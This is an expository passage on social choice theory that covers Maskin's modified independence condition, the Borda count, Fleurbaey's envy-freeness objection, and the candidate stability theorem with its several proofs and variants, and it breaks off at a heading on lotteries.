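Exchangeability is reasonable if society chooses its rule long before it knows which alternatives will arise, but less so once people know the candidates. Suppose everyone considers b and c almost identical. One voter values a at 10, c at 1 and b at 0, and another values a at 10, b at 1 and c at 0. Their gaps between a and b are 10 and 9, but the Borda count puts a two points ahead of b on the first ballot and one point ahead on the second. Maskin's inequality holds on average over many possible uses of a rule, so it can be a poor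 guide to a particular election.

The inequality also compares possible gaps for a single voter, but an election has to weigh voters against one another. Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks a two places above b cancels two voters who rank b one place above a. Maskin acknowledges that no single axiom states this tradeoff directly and that it follows only from all of them together. Arrow rejected such comparisons between people.

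Asking voters how strongly they feel would avoid the need to guess, but Arrow thought no reliable test of this existed. Economists can measure utilities by offering lotteries, but Maskin objects that a taste for risk is not the same as strength of preference. Voters could also exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin prove in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* that voters can manipulate any voting rule that uses reported intensities, and Maskin notes that the incentive exists even with two candidates. Voters can misreport rankings too. The 45 voters in Profile 2 might have put c above b only to hurt b.

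Other theorists accept preferences over lotteries as evidence. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* describes a condition from Dhillon and Mertens (1999), *independence of redundant alternatives*. An alternative is redundant if every voter considers some lottery over the remaining ones just as good, for instance if every voter is indifferent between c and a coin toss between a and b. The condition lets the group ignore redundant alternatives, but not every alternative outside the pair it is comparing.

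### Maskin's modified condition and the Borda count

Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The collective order of x and y must be the same in two profiles if every voter does both of the following:

- orders x and y the same way in both profiles
- ranks the same number of other alternatives between x and y in both profiles.

The Borda count satisfies Maskin's condition, which holds fixed each voter's ranking of x and y and the number of alternatives between them, because these determine how many points each ballot adds to the difference between their scores. Plurality violates the condition. If the 25 voters in Profile 1 who rank c>b>a move c to the bottom, b is still directly above a on their ballots, but plurality changes from ranking a above b to ranking b above a. Maskin also argues that the condition is strong enough to prevent spoilers,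 which Holliday and Pacuit dispute. Maskin's 2020 version also fixed which alternatives lie between x and y. Saari had proposed the version that fixes only their number in the 1990s.

Maskin proves that a continuous social welfare function satisfies the modified condition and the following five axioms if and only if it is the Borda count:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the function accepts every profile of rankings without ties.
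- *Anonymity*: it treats voters alike.
- *Neutrality*: it treats alternatives alike.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if some voters raise x relative to y, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and any tie between them breaks in favour of x.
- *Ranking consistency*: if several separate groups of voters produce the same collective ranking, without ties, its top alternative is also top when the groups vote together.

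*Continuity* requires that if x ranks at least as high as y in every one of a sequence of profiles that converge to a limit profile, x also ranks at least as high as y in the limit profile. This makes sense only if vote shares can vary smoothly, so Maskin assumes an infinite electorate.

Part of the proof needs only three alternatives and the ballots of Profile 3. If a third of the electorate submits each of a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie. Both a>b>c and c>a>b place a directly above b, so by the modified condition voters can switch between these two rankings without affecting the order of a and b. Therefore a and b tie whenever two thirds of the voters place a directly above b and the other third rank b>c>a. By positive responsiveness, a finishes above b if more than two thirds place a directly above b and the rest rank b>c>a, and below b if fewer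 than two thirds do.

This is the Borda count on these ballots, because a voter who ranks a directly above b puts a one point ahead, and a voter who ranks b>c>a puts b two points ahead. For the remaining profiles, Maskin finds four simple mixtures of ballots that also force a tie between a and b, uses ranking consistency to combine them, and shows that the combinations cover every profile in which a and b have equal Borda scores.

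A supporter of majority rule will also object to what follows from the three-way tie. Suppose two voters rank a>b>c and one ranks b>c>a. Candidate a has two of the three first places and beats both rivals, but the modified condition, with equal treatment of voters and candidates, requires a and b to tie. Holliday and Pacuit reject the condition for the same reason they reject Arrow's, which is that it carries a result over from a profile with a cycle to one without. The tie between a and b is reasonable only if we accept that the third voter's preference for b over a counts twice as much as each of the other voters' preferences for a over b.

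Every axiom in the theorem is necessary. Instant runoff fails only the modified condition, a Borda count that gives some voters extra weight fails only anonymity, and a function that always declares a complete tie fails only positive responsiveness.

The mathematician Gabriel Gendler found a rule for three alternatives that fails only ranking consistency. Let p₂ be the share of voters who rank a two places above b, and p₁ the share who rank a one place above b. Let q₂ and q₁ be the corresponding shares for b over a. The rule ranks a above b when

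> (6 + p₂ + q₁)(2p₂ − q₁) + (6 + p₁ + q₂)(p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

The Borda count adds 2p₂ − q₁ and p₁ − 2q₂, but Gendler's rule gives them slightly different weights. Suppose 27 voters rank a>c>b, 63 rank b>a>c and 10 rank a>b>c. The Borda count ranks a above b by 137 points to 136. In Gendler's formula the total is −0.011, so b finishes above a.

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules of this sort for three candidates and either an infinite or a sufficiently large finite electorate. They satisfy the modified condition, unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto condition. If voters may submit only the three rankings in Profile 3, however, a finite electorate has to use a form of the Borda count even if positive responsiveness isn't required. The modified condition therefore doesn't single out the Borda count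 by itself. Someone who accepts Maskin's argument about intensity but doesn't accept ranking consistency can still use a different rule.

The theorem's assumption of infinitely many voters is a smaller problem, because Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend the result to finite numbers of voters in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. They replace continuity with an axiom requiring that a small change in voters' preferences should not change the outcome too much. Maskin's theorem still concerns complete rankings, and he leaves open how far it extends to rules that only name a winner.

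### Fairness

In 2007 the economist Marc Fleurbaey raised an objection to independence that does not involve elections or strength of preference. The example, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two states. In state S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. In state T, an apple and an orange have been moved from Bob to Ann, so she has eleven apples and three oranges and he has two apples and ten oranges. Both care only about their own fruit and always want more, so Ann prefers T to S and Bob prefers S to T.

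A distribution is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Suppose first that Ann and Bob both value seven apples as much as nine oranges. Each would then be equally happy with either basket in S, so S is envy-free. In T, both would rather have Ann's basket, so Bob envies Ann. If society prefers envy-free distributions when other things are equal, it should rank S above T.

Now suppose that both value nine apples as much as seven oranges. The two baskets in T are then equally good, but in S both people prefer Bob's. Society should rank T above S. Ann still prefers T to S, and Bob still prefers S to T, so Arrow's independence requires the collective order of S and T to stay the same. But their comparisons of S and T with the states in which they exchange baskets have changed. These states are the "irrelevant" alternatives, and without them we cannot tell who envies whom.

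Arrow's condition allows society to consider facts other than preferences, such as who is rich. This does not answer Fleurbaey's objection, because envy depends on preferences. A defender of the condition could measure fairness by the amounts of fruit alone, but that would ignore whether people like what they receive.

Fleurbaey instead adopts *weak independence*, which he credits to Hansson and the economist Elisha Pazner. Under this condition, the collective order of two options may depend on people's preferences between them and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either one. In the example, Ann and Bob are indifferent between S and the exchange of baskets in one case but not in the other, so the collective order may differ between the two cases. Fleurbaey describes social welfare functions that satisfy weak independence and Arrow's other requirements.

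Weak independence is useful for dividing goods, where a person can find many different baskets equally good. But in an election where voters rank the candidates without ties, it is equivalent to Arrow's independence, because no voter finds any other candidate exactly as good as a or b.

Some theorists use the same name for a different condition, due to Donald Campbell and Nick Baigent. If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking may place x above y in one and tie them in the other, but it must not reverse their order. This allows a to lose its lead over b when a cycle appears, as Holliday and Pacuit recommend, but rules out the reversals that plurality and the Borda count produce. Coban and Sanver escape Arrow's theorem by weakening the Pareto condition as well, and find a fairly rich class of social welfare functions that satisfy this version of independence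 without concentrating power in one person.

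## Candidate stability defined

Arrow's independence and its weaker relatives compare different ballots over the same candidates. In many elections, though, candidates choose whether to run. Before the 2017 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round, and the Green candidate Yannick Jadot withdrew to help the Socialist Benoît Hamon. Macron reached the second round and Hamon did not (Lang, Maudet and colleagues 2025, *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*). In Slovakia in 2019, Robert Mistrík stepped down and backed Zuzana Čaputová (Cechlárová and Schlotter 2026, *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*). Candidate stability requires that a voting procedure never give a candidate this kind of reason to withdraw.

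### The entry model

Dutta and colleagues treat an election as a two-stage game with finitely many voters and at least three potential candidates, some of whom may also be voters. In the first stage, the potential candidates simultaneously decide whether to run. In the second, a voting procedure selects a winner from those who do. With only two potential candidates, majority voting would pose no problem, because the winner would still win if the loser withdrew.

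Everybody in the model, including candidates who have no vote, ranks all the potential candidates without ties. Each candidate ranks themselves first, which is a natural assumption if the winner can carry out their own favourite policy. A candidate may rank the others in any order, and cares only about who wins.

Lang and colleagues point out that candidates need not know how people will vote, or even how many will, as long as they know who would win from each slate. When all the others are running, a candidate who is thinking of leaving needs to know only who wins if they stay and who wins if they leave.

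The model leaves out campaign costs and publicity, which later papers have added. If running cost anything, losing candidates would have a reason to withdraw even under a dictatorship, where their leaving never affects the result.

Voters need not vote honestly. A voting procedure specifies who wins from each slate in each profile, so it can describe voters who anticipate later stages of the vote, provided the result depends only on their preferences among the candidates who are running.

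### The two definitions

Let X be the full slate of potential candidates and X−a that slate without candidate a. Let V(S, R) be the winner from slate S under the procedure when the preference profile is R. R also includes the rankings of candidates who do not vote, but these do not affect V.

A procedure satisfies *candidate stability* if, for every potential candidate a and every profile R,

> V(X, R) = V(X−a, R), or a prefers V(X, R) to V(X−a, R).

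Candidate stability means that no candidate gets a better result by staying out when all the others run. It is then a *Nash equilibrium* for every candidate to run, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

A procedure satisfies *strong candidate stability* if, for every potential candidate a and every profile R,

> if V(X, R) ≠ a, then V(X−a, R) = V(X, R).

This condition requires that when every candidate runs, the withdrawal of any one loser leaves the winner unchanged, whether or not the loser would have liked the change.

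In the 1998 draft of the paper, which is freely available online, "candidate stable" means the strong condition and "weakly candidate stable" means the Nash condition. This report uses the names from the version that Dutta and colleagues published in *Econometrica* in 2001, as do Ehlers and Weymark.

### Does it matter what the loser wants?

In Profile 1, plurality elects a when all three candidates run. If c withdraws, c's 25 supporters vote for b, who then beats a, so plurality violates strong candidate stability.

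Whether c has a reason to withdraw depends on c's own opinion of a and b. If c agrees with the 25 supporters and prefers b, withdrawing brings a better result. If c prefers a, it brings a worse one, and universal entry is an equilibrium in this election. (If b withdrew, a would beat c by 75 to 25.)

Candidate stability must hold at every profile, which makes it equivalent to strong candidate stability when no candidate votes. Strong candidate stability implies candidate stability even if candidates vote. Under the strong condition, a loser who withdraws doesn't change the outcome, and a winner who withdraws is replaced by someone they like less, so neither gains by withdrawing.

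For the converse, suppose that no candidate votes and that a procedure violates the strong form. Then in some profile x wins when everybody runs, but a different candidate y wins if some loser a withdraws. Suppose a ranks a first and y above x, which is possible because a is neither x nor y. Since a has no vote, this ranking changes no ballot, and the procedure still elects x if a runs and y if a withdraws. So a gains by withdrawing, and the procedure violates candidate stability too.

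Ehlers and Weymark observe that the proof uses only the assumption that the preferences of people without a vote don't affect the result. It does not need unanimity, or even the rule that absent candidates' opinions don't count.

The assumption that candidates may hold any opinion of their rivals is open to doubt. A Green may prefer a Socialist to a conservative, and voters' rankings probably reflect this. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) ties candidates' preferences to the ballots through *clones*, candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. In its model, the smaller the set of clones that contains both a candidate and the winner, the more the candidate likes that winner.

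In Maskin's stylized Republican primary, instant runoff elects Trump, but without Cruz it would elect Kasich by 60 to 40. Every voter ranks Trump and Kasich next to each other, so the two are clones and Cruz is equally distant from both. Under Berker and colleagues' assumption, Cruz does not care which of them wins, so he has no reason to withdraw even though doing so would change the winner.

They prove that, under this assumption, running is always at least as good for a candidate as withdrawing in any rule that clones cannot upset, such as instant runoff. Plurality lacks this property. In an example with 12 voters, an outsider wins with four first places, while two clones have three and two. If the clone with two withdraws, the other wins with five, which the withdrawing candidate prefers.

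The equivalence can also fail if candidates vote, because a change in a candidate's preferences may then change that candidate's ballot. Dutta and colleagues show this with a procedure for three candidates, a, b and c, who all vote, and one outside voter. The outside voter alone picks the winner if only two candidates run. If all three run, only the candidates vote, first on two of the three and then between the winner and the third. Each vote is decided by majority, and the outside voter sets the order.

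Suppose b and c both rank a second, and the outsider likes c best. With all three running, a beats b with c's support and beats c with b's support, so a wins in any order. If b withdraws, the outsider picks c. The winner changes, which violates the strong form, but b prefers a to c and so stays in the race.

If b preferred c to a, as the proof requires, b would vote for c against a, and c would beat a. The outsider could then choose an order in which c wins with everybody running, and b's withdrawal would make no difference. This procedure satisfies candidate stability but not the strong form, because a losing candidate who can change the winner never wants to.

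### Majority cycles

Candidate stability fails under plurality in the Profile 1 example because the loser draws first places away from a similar rival. It can also fail when every vote is a majority vote between two candidates, as an example from Dutta and colleagues shows. Under *successive elimination*, the group votes between the first two candidates in a fixed order, then between the winner and the next, and so on. Suppose that a meets b first, the winner meets c, and the voters have the rankings of Profile 3: a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b.

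Voters who think ahead reason backward from the last vote. If a reaches it, c wins, because voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. If b reaches it, b wins, because voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between c and b. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b, so both vote for b in the first round, and b wins the last vote. Voter 1 likes a best but votes against a, because if a won the first round, c would win the last vote, and voter 1 likes c least.

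If c withdraws, a beats b with the support of voters 1 and 3. Candidate c loses either way, but withdrawing changes the winner from b to a. If c shares voter 3's ranking of c>a>b, c will want to withdraw.

The problem would remain if everyone voted honestly. Candidate a would beat b in the first vote and lose to c in the second, so c would win. The losing candidate who could change the outcome would then be a, since b would beat c if a withdrew. Elections in which both voters and candidates act strategically became a separate research topic, which Brill and Conitzer studied in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy* (2015).

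No other way of counting the three-candidate vote would help, as long as majority rule decides between two. In Profile 3, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Whoever wins the three-way election, one of the losers can change the result:

| Winner when all three run | Loser who withdraws | New winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | b |

The loser whose withdrawal changes the outcome is always the one the winner beats head to head. *Stable Voting* (2021) notes that in any three-candidate cycle, this candidate's departure leaves the winner facing the only rival they lose to. If the other loser leaves instead, the winner faces a candidate they beat and still wins. If each candidate also shares the ranking of the voter who puts them first, then in every row the loser whose withdrawal changes the outcome prefers the new winner to the old one.

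Not everyone regards this as a fault in the procedure. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) describe a cycle in which a beats c by a single vote, b beats a by more, and c beats b by more still. They think c should win, since c's defeat is the narrowest, but that a should win if b had never run, since a beats c. Both judgments are reasonable, and together they violate strong candidate stability. Holliday and Pacuit object that the condition ignores how the voters compare a with b. When b enters, a loses first place, but a majority prefers b to a.

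This is a good argument against treating strong candidate stability as a test of who deserves to win. It matters less for questions about incentives. Even if c should win when b runs, b still has a reason to drop out if b prefers a to c, and a then wins.

### One withdrawal from the full slate

Both conditions require very little, since they compare the full slate only with slates missing one candidate. The strong form exempts winners because their withdrawal must change the result, and the plain form doesn't restrict them because no candidate prefers another to themselves.

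Candidate stability considers only withdrawals by a single candidate. Suppose 45 voters rank a>b>c>d, 31 rank b>c>d>a, 12 rank c>b>d>a and 12 rank d>b>c>a. Plurality elects a. If either c or d leaves alone, b rises to 43 votes, and if b leaves, c rises to 43, so a still wins with 45 in each case. But if c and d leave together, b wins by 55 to 45. Universal entry is a Nash equilibrium in this election even if c and d both prefer b to a. Plurality violates candidate stability because of other profiles, such as Profile 1.

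The conditions apply only when every potential candidate is running. For example, with four potential candidates, a procedure could elect voter 1's favourite whenever three or more run and use majority rule when two run. If all four run and one loser withdraws, voter 1's favourite still wins, so the procedure satisfies strong candidate stability. But suppose that only a, b and c are running, that voter 1's favourite is a, and that most voters prefer b to a. Then a wins, but if c withdraws, b wins instead.

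The same procedure shows the limits of the argument from Profile 3, which relies on two-candidate votes. With three potential candidates, one withdrawal from the full slate leads to such a vote. With four, it takes two withdrawals, and neither condition covers that case. A procedure can therefore satisfy strong candidate stability even if its two-way choices form a cycle, which no single ranking could produce. For this reason, Dutta and colleagues explain, Arrow's theorem does not directly settle which procedures are candidate stable.

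Candidate stability is weaker than two other conditions a game theorist might impose. One is that running be a *dominant strategy*, meaning at least as good as withdrawing whatever the other candidates do. The other is that universal entry be the only equilibrium.

### The choice axiom and Arrow's independence

When there is a single winner, Arrow's choice axiom is the same as contraction consistency, which requires that whoever wins from a slate also wins from any smaller slate that still includes them. Strong candidate stability requires this only when the smaller slate is the full slate with one candidate removed.

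Two different slates that are each missing one candidate never contain each other, so the limited axiom applies only to the pairs X and X−a, for each candidate a. If a wins from X, the axiom requires nothing, because a is not in X−a. If another candidate wins from X, the axiom requires that candidate to win from X−a too. Strong candidate stability requires the same thing in each case.

The match still holds if the procedure may declare ties. Ehlers and Weymark use Hülya Eraslan and Andrew McLennan's version of strong candidate stability. It requires that when a candidate a is deleted, the new winners are exactly the original winners other than a, unless a was the only winner. Arrow's Borda example violates this version because deleting y turns x's outright win into a tie.

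The plain form is harder to extend to ties, because a candidate must compare outcomes such as a win for b and a tie between b and c. Carmelo Rodríguez-Álvarez solved this by assigning each candidate a probability of being chosen and letting people compare sets of winners by expected satisfaction. If no candidate votes, the plain and strong forms are again equivalent.

Arrow's independence, by contrast, keeps the alternatives fixed and changes the ballots. Its nearest counterpart in the entry model is the requirement that a voting procedure use only preferences among the candidates who are running. Dutta and colleagues note the similarity and call their requirement very weak, since most common voting methods satisfy it.

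The Borda count follows this rule if the group recounts the ballots for each slate, and satisfies strong candidate stability if the group ranks all the candidates once, but neither version does both. Dutta and colleagues prove that only dictatorial procedures satisfy both requirements and unanimity.

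## The candidate stability theorem

Dutta and colleagues published the main theorem about candidate stability in 2001. It covers elections with at least three potential candidates, none of whom votes, and voters who may rank the candidates in any order without ties. Suppose a method of choosing a winner from each slate satisfies unanimity, candidate stability and independence of infeasible alternatives. Every voting procedure satisfies the last condition by definition. Then there is one voter whose favourite among the running candidates wins whenever all, or all but one, of the potential candidates run. Ehlers and Weymark call this voter a *dictator for large elections*. The theorem implies that if a unanimous voting procedure has no such voter, there is at least one profile in which some candidate would do better by leaving the full field.

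With ten potential candidates, the theorem guarantees that the dictator prevails on only 11 of the 1,023 possible slates. On the other 1,012, the group could use majority rule, instant runoff or any other rule that respects unanimity. If ten people could run but no more than five ever do, the dictator may never decide an election. But candidate stability then offers no protection either, because it covers only withdrawals from the full field of ten. A group that wants protection in every election could require that running always be a dominant strategy. Dutta and colleagues note that under this much stronger condition, one voter dictates on every slate.

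### Moving one candidate on the ballots

In 2003, Ehlers and Weymark published a much shorter proof than the original. It begins with the equivalence from the previous section. Since no candidate votes, candidate stability implies strong candidate stability, so the winner never changes when one losing candidate withdraws from the full set of candidates.

It follows that if w wins when everyone runs, and some voters then move only one other candidate, z, up or down their ballots, the new winner must be either w or z.

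To see why, suppose z withdraws. Before the change, w still wins without z, by strong candidate stability. The change affects only z's position, so the ballots without z stay the same, and w also wins without z after the change. If a candidate other than z wins the full election after the change, that candidate must also win when z withdraws, and so must be w.

Plurality violates this. In Profile 1, moving c from first to second place on 25 ballots changes the winner from a to b, even though c is the candidate who moved.

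### From unanimity to the Pareto condition

Unanimity is much weaker than the Pareto condition, which forbids electing y when everybody prefers another running candidate x to y. Ehlers and Weymark's main step is to show that, given the other two conditions, unanimity implies the Pareto condition on the full slate and on every slate missing one candidate.

Take four candidates, x, y, u and v. Suppose that everyone prefers x to y but y wins when all four run. Let every voter move u to last place. By the argument above, the winner is now y or u. Next let every voter move v to last place. By the same argument, the winner is now y, u or v. But every voter now ranks x first, so x must win by unanimity. This contradiction shows that y could not have won. With more candidates, the voters move each candidate other than x and y to last place in turn, and at every step the winner is either the previous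 winner or the candidate who has just moved.

Suppose every candidate except c is running, and y wins even though everyone prefers x to y. Let every voter move c to last place. Since c is not running, y still wins. If c now joins the race, the winner must be y or c, because any other winner would also have to win without c. But everyone prefers x to both y and c, so by the previous paragraph neither can win the full election.

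### The Grether–Plott theorem

Arrow's theorem for choices from slates applies to rules that cover every slate, including pairs. In 1982 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott proved a version for rules that cover only large slates. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and a rule chooses from every slate with at least k members, where k is smaller than the total number of alternatives. If the rule accepts every profile, it cannot satisfy all four of Arrow's choice axiom, independence of infeasible alternatives, the Pareto condition for slates, and the ban on dictators. Their theorem allows voters to be indifferent, but it also holds when ballots have no ties, which is the version needed here.

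The candidate stability theorem follows immediately. Let m be the number of potential candidates and k = m−1, so that the rule covers the full slate and every slate missing one candidate. On these slates, strong candidate stability is equivalent to Arrow's choice axiom. Every voting procedure satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives, and we have already derived the Pareto condition from unanimity. The procedure must therefore violate the one remaining condition, non-dictatorship.

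The number k must be smaller than m because, if a rule covers only the full slate, there are no other slates for its choices to be consistent with. The Borda count with a fixed tie-break satisfies all four conditions if nobody withdraws. The impossibility returns once the rule must also cover the slates with one candidate missing.

Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, explain how such large slates can reveal anything about pairs, using a construction like the one that derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's. To choose from a slate S of any size, the voters move its members to the top of their ballots without changing their relative order, then hold the full election.

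Suppose the original procedure satisfies the conditions of the theorem. The extended rule then has the following properties:

- It always chooses a member of S. Everyone prefers each member of S to each outsider, so the Pareto condition rules out the outsiders.
- It depends only on preferences within S. Two profiles that agree on S differ, after the move, only in the order of the outsiders. If the voters rearrange the outsiders one at a time, the winner can only stay the same or become the outsider who moved, and no outsider can win.
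- It passes the removal test. Suppose w wins from a slate T and also belongs to a smaller slate S inside T. The voters can move the members of T who are not in S below S one at a time. At each step the winner stays w or becomes the candidate who moved, but everyone now prefers w to that candidate.
- It satisfies the Pareto condition, because the voters keep their own order of the members of S.

The extended rule therefore meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem for slates, so some voter dictates it. It also agrees with the original procedure whenever at most one candidate is missing. The two are identical on the full slate. If c is missing, moving everyone else to the top puts c last on every ballot. The full election then elects somebody other than c, and that candidate must also win when c withdraws. The voter who dictates the extended rule is therefore a dictator for large elections under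 the original procedure.

Man and Takayama combine the construction with their own general theorem instead of Arrow's. Its consistency condition requires that if a slate contains any of the options chosen from the full set of alternatives, the choice from that slate is exactly the ones it contains. Together with independence of infeasible alternatives and a form of unanimity, this condition implies that there is a dictator. They derive Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the candidate stability theorem as special cases.

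### The original proof

Dutta and colleagues could not apply Arrow's theorem directly because, with four or more potential candidates, a stable procedure's choices between pairs of candidates can form a cycle. They noted in their 1998 draft that the Grether–Plott theorem would prove the result if unanimity were replaced by the Pareto condition, but they worked only with unanimity and took another route. Ehlers and Weymark derived the Pareto condition, which made the Grether–Plott proof possible.

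The original proof starts with profiles in which every voter ranks the same three candidates, a, b and c, above all the others, with each voter's order of the other candidates fixed for now. Unanimity and stability imply that one of the three must win the full election, and that if one of them withdraws, one of the other two wins. If two of the three withdraw, the remaining one is everybody's favourite and wins by unanimity. These choices are consistent with a ranking of the three, so Arrow's theorem applies and gives a dictator for this small set of profiles.

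The rest of the proof shows that the dictator is always the same person. Suppose Ann dictates for one arrangement of the other candidates and Bob dictates for a second, which differs only in where voters place d. Let Ann rank a first and Bob rank b first in both. Then a wins under the first arrangement and b under the second. By stability, each must still win under its arrangement if d withdraws. But without d the two sets of ballots are identical, so they must have the same winner. Ann and Bob are therefore the same voter. A similar argument covers different sets of three top candidates, and the last step extends the result to all other profiles by swapping candidates on one ballot at a time.

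*Strategic candidacy, monotonicity, and strategy-proofness* (2005) gives a third proof. It shows that if a voting rule satisfies unanimity and candidate stability, no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the rule has a dictator. The converse fails, because a rule can give voters no reason to misreport and still not be candidate stable. Suppose voter 1 chooses the winner when every candidate runs and voter 2 chooses when any candidate is missing. No voter has a reason to misreport, but a losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing.

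### Dropping one condition at a time

Each of the following procedures satisfies all but one of the conditions, assuming there are several voters.

| Procedure | Unanimity | Uses only preferences among those running | Candidate stability | No dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, ranking once | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First name in alphabetical order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successive elimination | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
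| Voter 1's favourite | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

One method ranks all the potential candidates by Borda score, breaking ties alphabetically, and elects the highest-ranked candidate on the slate. It is stable because the ranking stays the same when a candidate withdraws, but voters' opinions of an absent candidate can decide the winner, as in Profile 2. It is unanimous because a candidate whom every voter ranks above the others on the slate gets more points than they do from every ballot.

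Electing whoever comes first in the alphabet is stable for the same reason, and it ignores preferences. It would elect Adams over Baker even if every voter preferred Baker.

Successive elimination is unanimous because a candidate whom every voter ranks first wins every vote they are in. It uses only preferences among the running candidates, but in Profile 3 a losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing.

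These examples show that the theorem is harder to escape than the table may suggest. Ranking once requires voters to rank everyone who might have run, and it can elect a candidate even when a majority prefer the only other candidate running. Giving up unanimity is worse, and most real elections give up stability instead.

### Elections that always have a Condorcet winner

The theorem also relies on voters being free to hold any rankings. If the only profiles that can occur are ones in which every slate has a Condorcet winner, then electing the Condorcet winner satisfies strong candidate stability, because a candidate who beats every rival head to head still does so after a loser withdraws.

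The same reasoning applies when several candidates withdraw at once. Lang, Maudet and Polukarov showed that while the Condorcet winner is running, no group of candidates can all benefit by changing their decisions about whether to run. The result does not change if the Condorcet winner stays, and a winning candidate never wants to leave.

With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, every slate has a Condorcet winner, since removing a candidate leaves preferences single-peaked. This ensures candidate stability if the voting rule elects that winner, but plurality rule may not. In an example from *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, nine voters choose among three candidates on a line, with a on the left, b in the middle and c on the right. Three voters rank a first, two rank b first and four rank c first, so plurality elects c. If a withdraws, a's three supporters vote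 for b, who wins by 5 to 4. If a's own preferences are also single-peaked, a prefers b to c and so gains by withdrawing.

When preferences are single-peaked, methods other than electing the Condorcet winner can also be stable. A group can order the voters from left to right by their favourite candidates and elect the favourite of the m-th voter. Samejima (2007), in *Strategic Candidacy and Single-Peakedness*, proved that these rules, with m fixed anywhere from 1 to the number of voters, are exactly those that satisfy candidate stability and some basic axioms. The basic axioms must exclude dictatorship, which is also stable.

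To see why these rules are stable, suppose that w is the m-th favourite and that a loser to the left of w withdraws. The voters who liked that candidate best now favour a neighbouring candidate on the line, who is either w or someone to the left of w. The other voters' favourites don't change. There are still fewer than m voters with favourites to the left of w, and still at least m with favourites at w or to its left, so w is still the m-th favourite. The same argument works when a loser to the right of w withdraws.

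In the example with nine voters, choosing the fifth favourite elects b, the Condorcet winner. Choosing the sixth elects c, even though five of the nine voters prefer b to c. With two candidates, the sixth-favourite rule elects the left-hand candidate only if at least six voters prefer that candidate. The rules in Samejima's family therefore differ in the threshold they set for the left-hand candidate, and only the median rule sets the same threshold for both candidates.

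### Candidates who vote

When a club elects a president from its own members, the candidates also vote. Each candidate ranks themselves first, so two voting candidates never agree on who is best in the full slate, and unanimity doesn't restrict the choice from it. Dutta and colleagues replace unanimity with *strong unanimity*, which ignores each voting candidate's preference for themselves. For example, if three of a club's ten members, a, b and c, might run, strong unanimity requires a to win when the other seven members rank a first and both b and c rank a second.

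If strong unanimity replaces unanimity, any voting procedure that satisfies strong candidate stability still has a dictator for large elections, and the dictator is a voter who is not a candidate. A dictator who was also a candidate would always win, even when strong unanimity required someone else to win. So if every voter is a potential candidate, no procedure satisfies the conditions.

Ehlers and Weymark prove this by letting each voting candidate submit any ranking, then moving that candidate to the top of their own ballot before choosing a winner. The enlarged procedure accepts every profile and satisfies unanimity, independence of infeasible alternatives and Arrow's choice axiom on large slates, so the earlier proof applies to it.

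The result does not extend to the plain (Nash) form of candidate stability, because the two forms differ when candidates vote. In the previous section's procedure, an outside voter picks the winner when two candidates run but only sets the order of the candidates' votes when three run. This procedure satisfies strong unanimity and candidate stability but has no dictator.

If the candidates' own votes form a cycle, the outsider can elect any of the three by choosing the order, and so elects their favourite. When a loser withdraws, the outsider picks the same favourite again. If there is no cycle, one candidate beats both of the others. Each loser must rank that winner second, so neither can get a better result by withdrawing. The outsider is not a dictator because a candidate who beats both of the others wins even if the outsider ranks them last.

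This exception covers few familiar voting methods. Ehlers and Weymark report that Dutta and colleagues also showed that, when candidates can vote, the plain form conflicts with the combination of a suitably weak unanimity condition and a monotonicity condition that many common methods satisfy.

### Several winners

Many voting rules can end in a tie, and a similar theorem holds for procedures that can name a set of winners. Eraslan and McLennan (2004), in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, study such procedures and also let voters be indifferent between candidates. They show that with at least three candidates, the only procedures that satisfy their version of strong candidate stability and a weak unanimity condition are *serial dictatorships*.

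A serial dictatorship puts the voters in a fixed order. The first voter's favourites stay in contention, then the second voter's favourites among these, and so on. A fixed ranking can settle any remaining tie. If no voter is ever indifferent, the first voter's favourite always wins alone, so allowing for sets of winners makes no difference.

Rodríguez-Álvarez (2006), in *Candidate stability and voting correspondences*, proved that if candidates do not vote and compare sets of winners by expected satisfaction, only dictatorial procedures are both unanimous and candidate stable.

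If candidates must treat every member of a set as equally likely to be the final winner, the procedure can also be *bidictatorial*, meaning that it selects the favourites of two fixed voters. Suppose these favourites are a and b, and that the first voter would switch to d if a withdrew. Let a value their own victory at 10, d's at 9 and b's at 0. Running gives a an expected value of 5 and withdrawing gives 4.5, so a stays.

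With unequal chances, a may prefer to withdraw in favour of d, whom a prefers to b and who has a better chance against b. Suppose b and d are each nine times as likely as a to win a tie-break. If a runs, a has a one-in-ten chance against b, which a values at 1. If a withdraws, b and d have equal chances, which a values at 4.5.

Rodríguez-Álvarez also considers other ways of comparing sets, some of which allow additional stable rules. The severity of the impossibility for sets of winners therefore depends on how candidates are assumed to view ties, an assumption that isn't needed when there is always a single winner.

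### Lotteries

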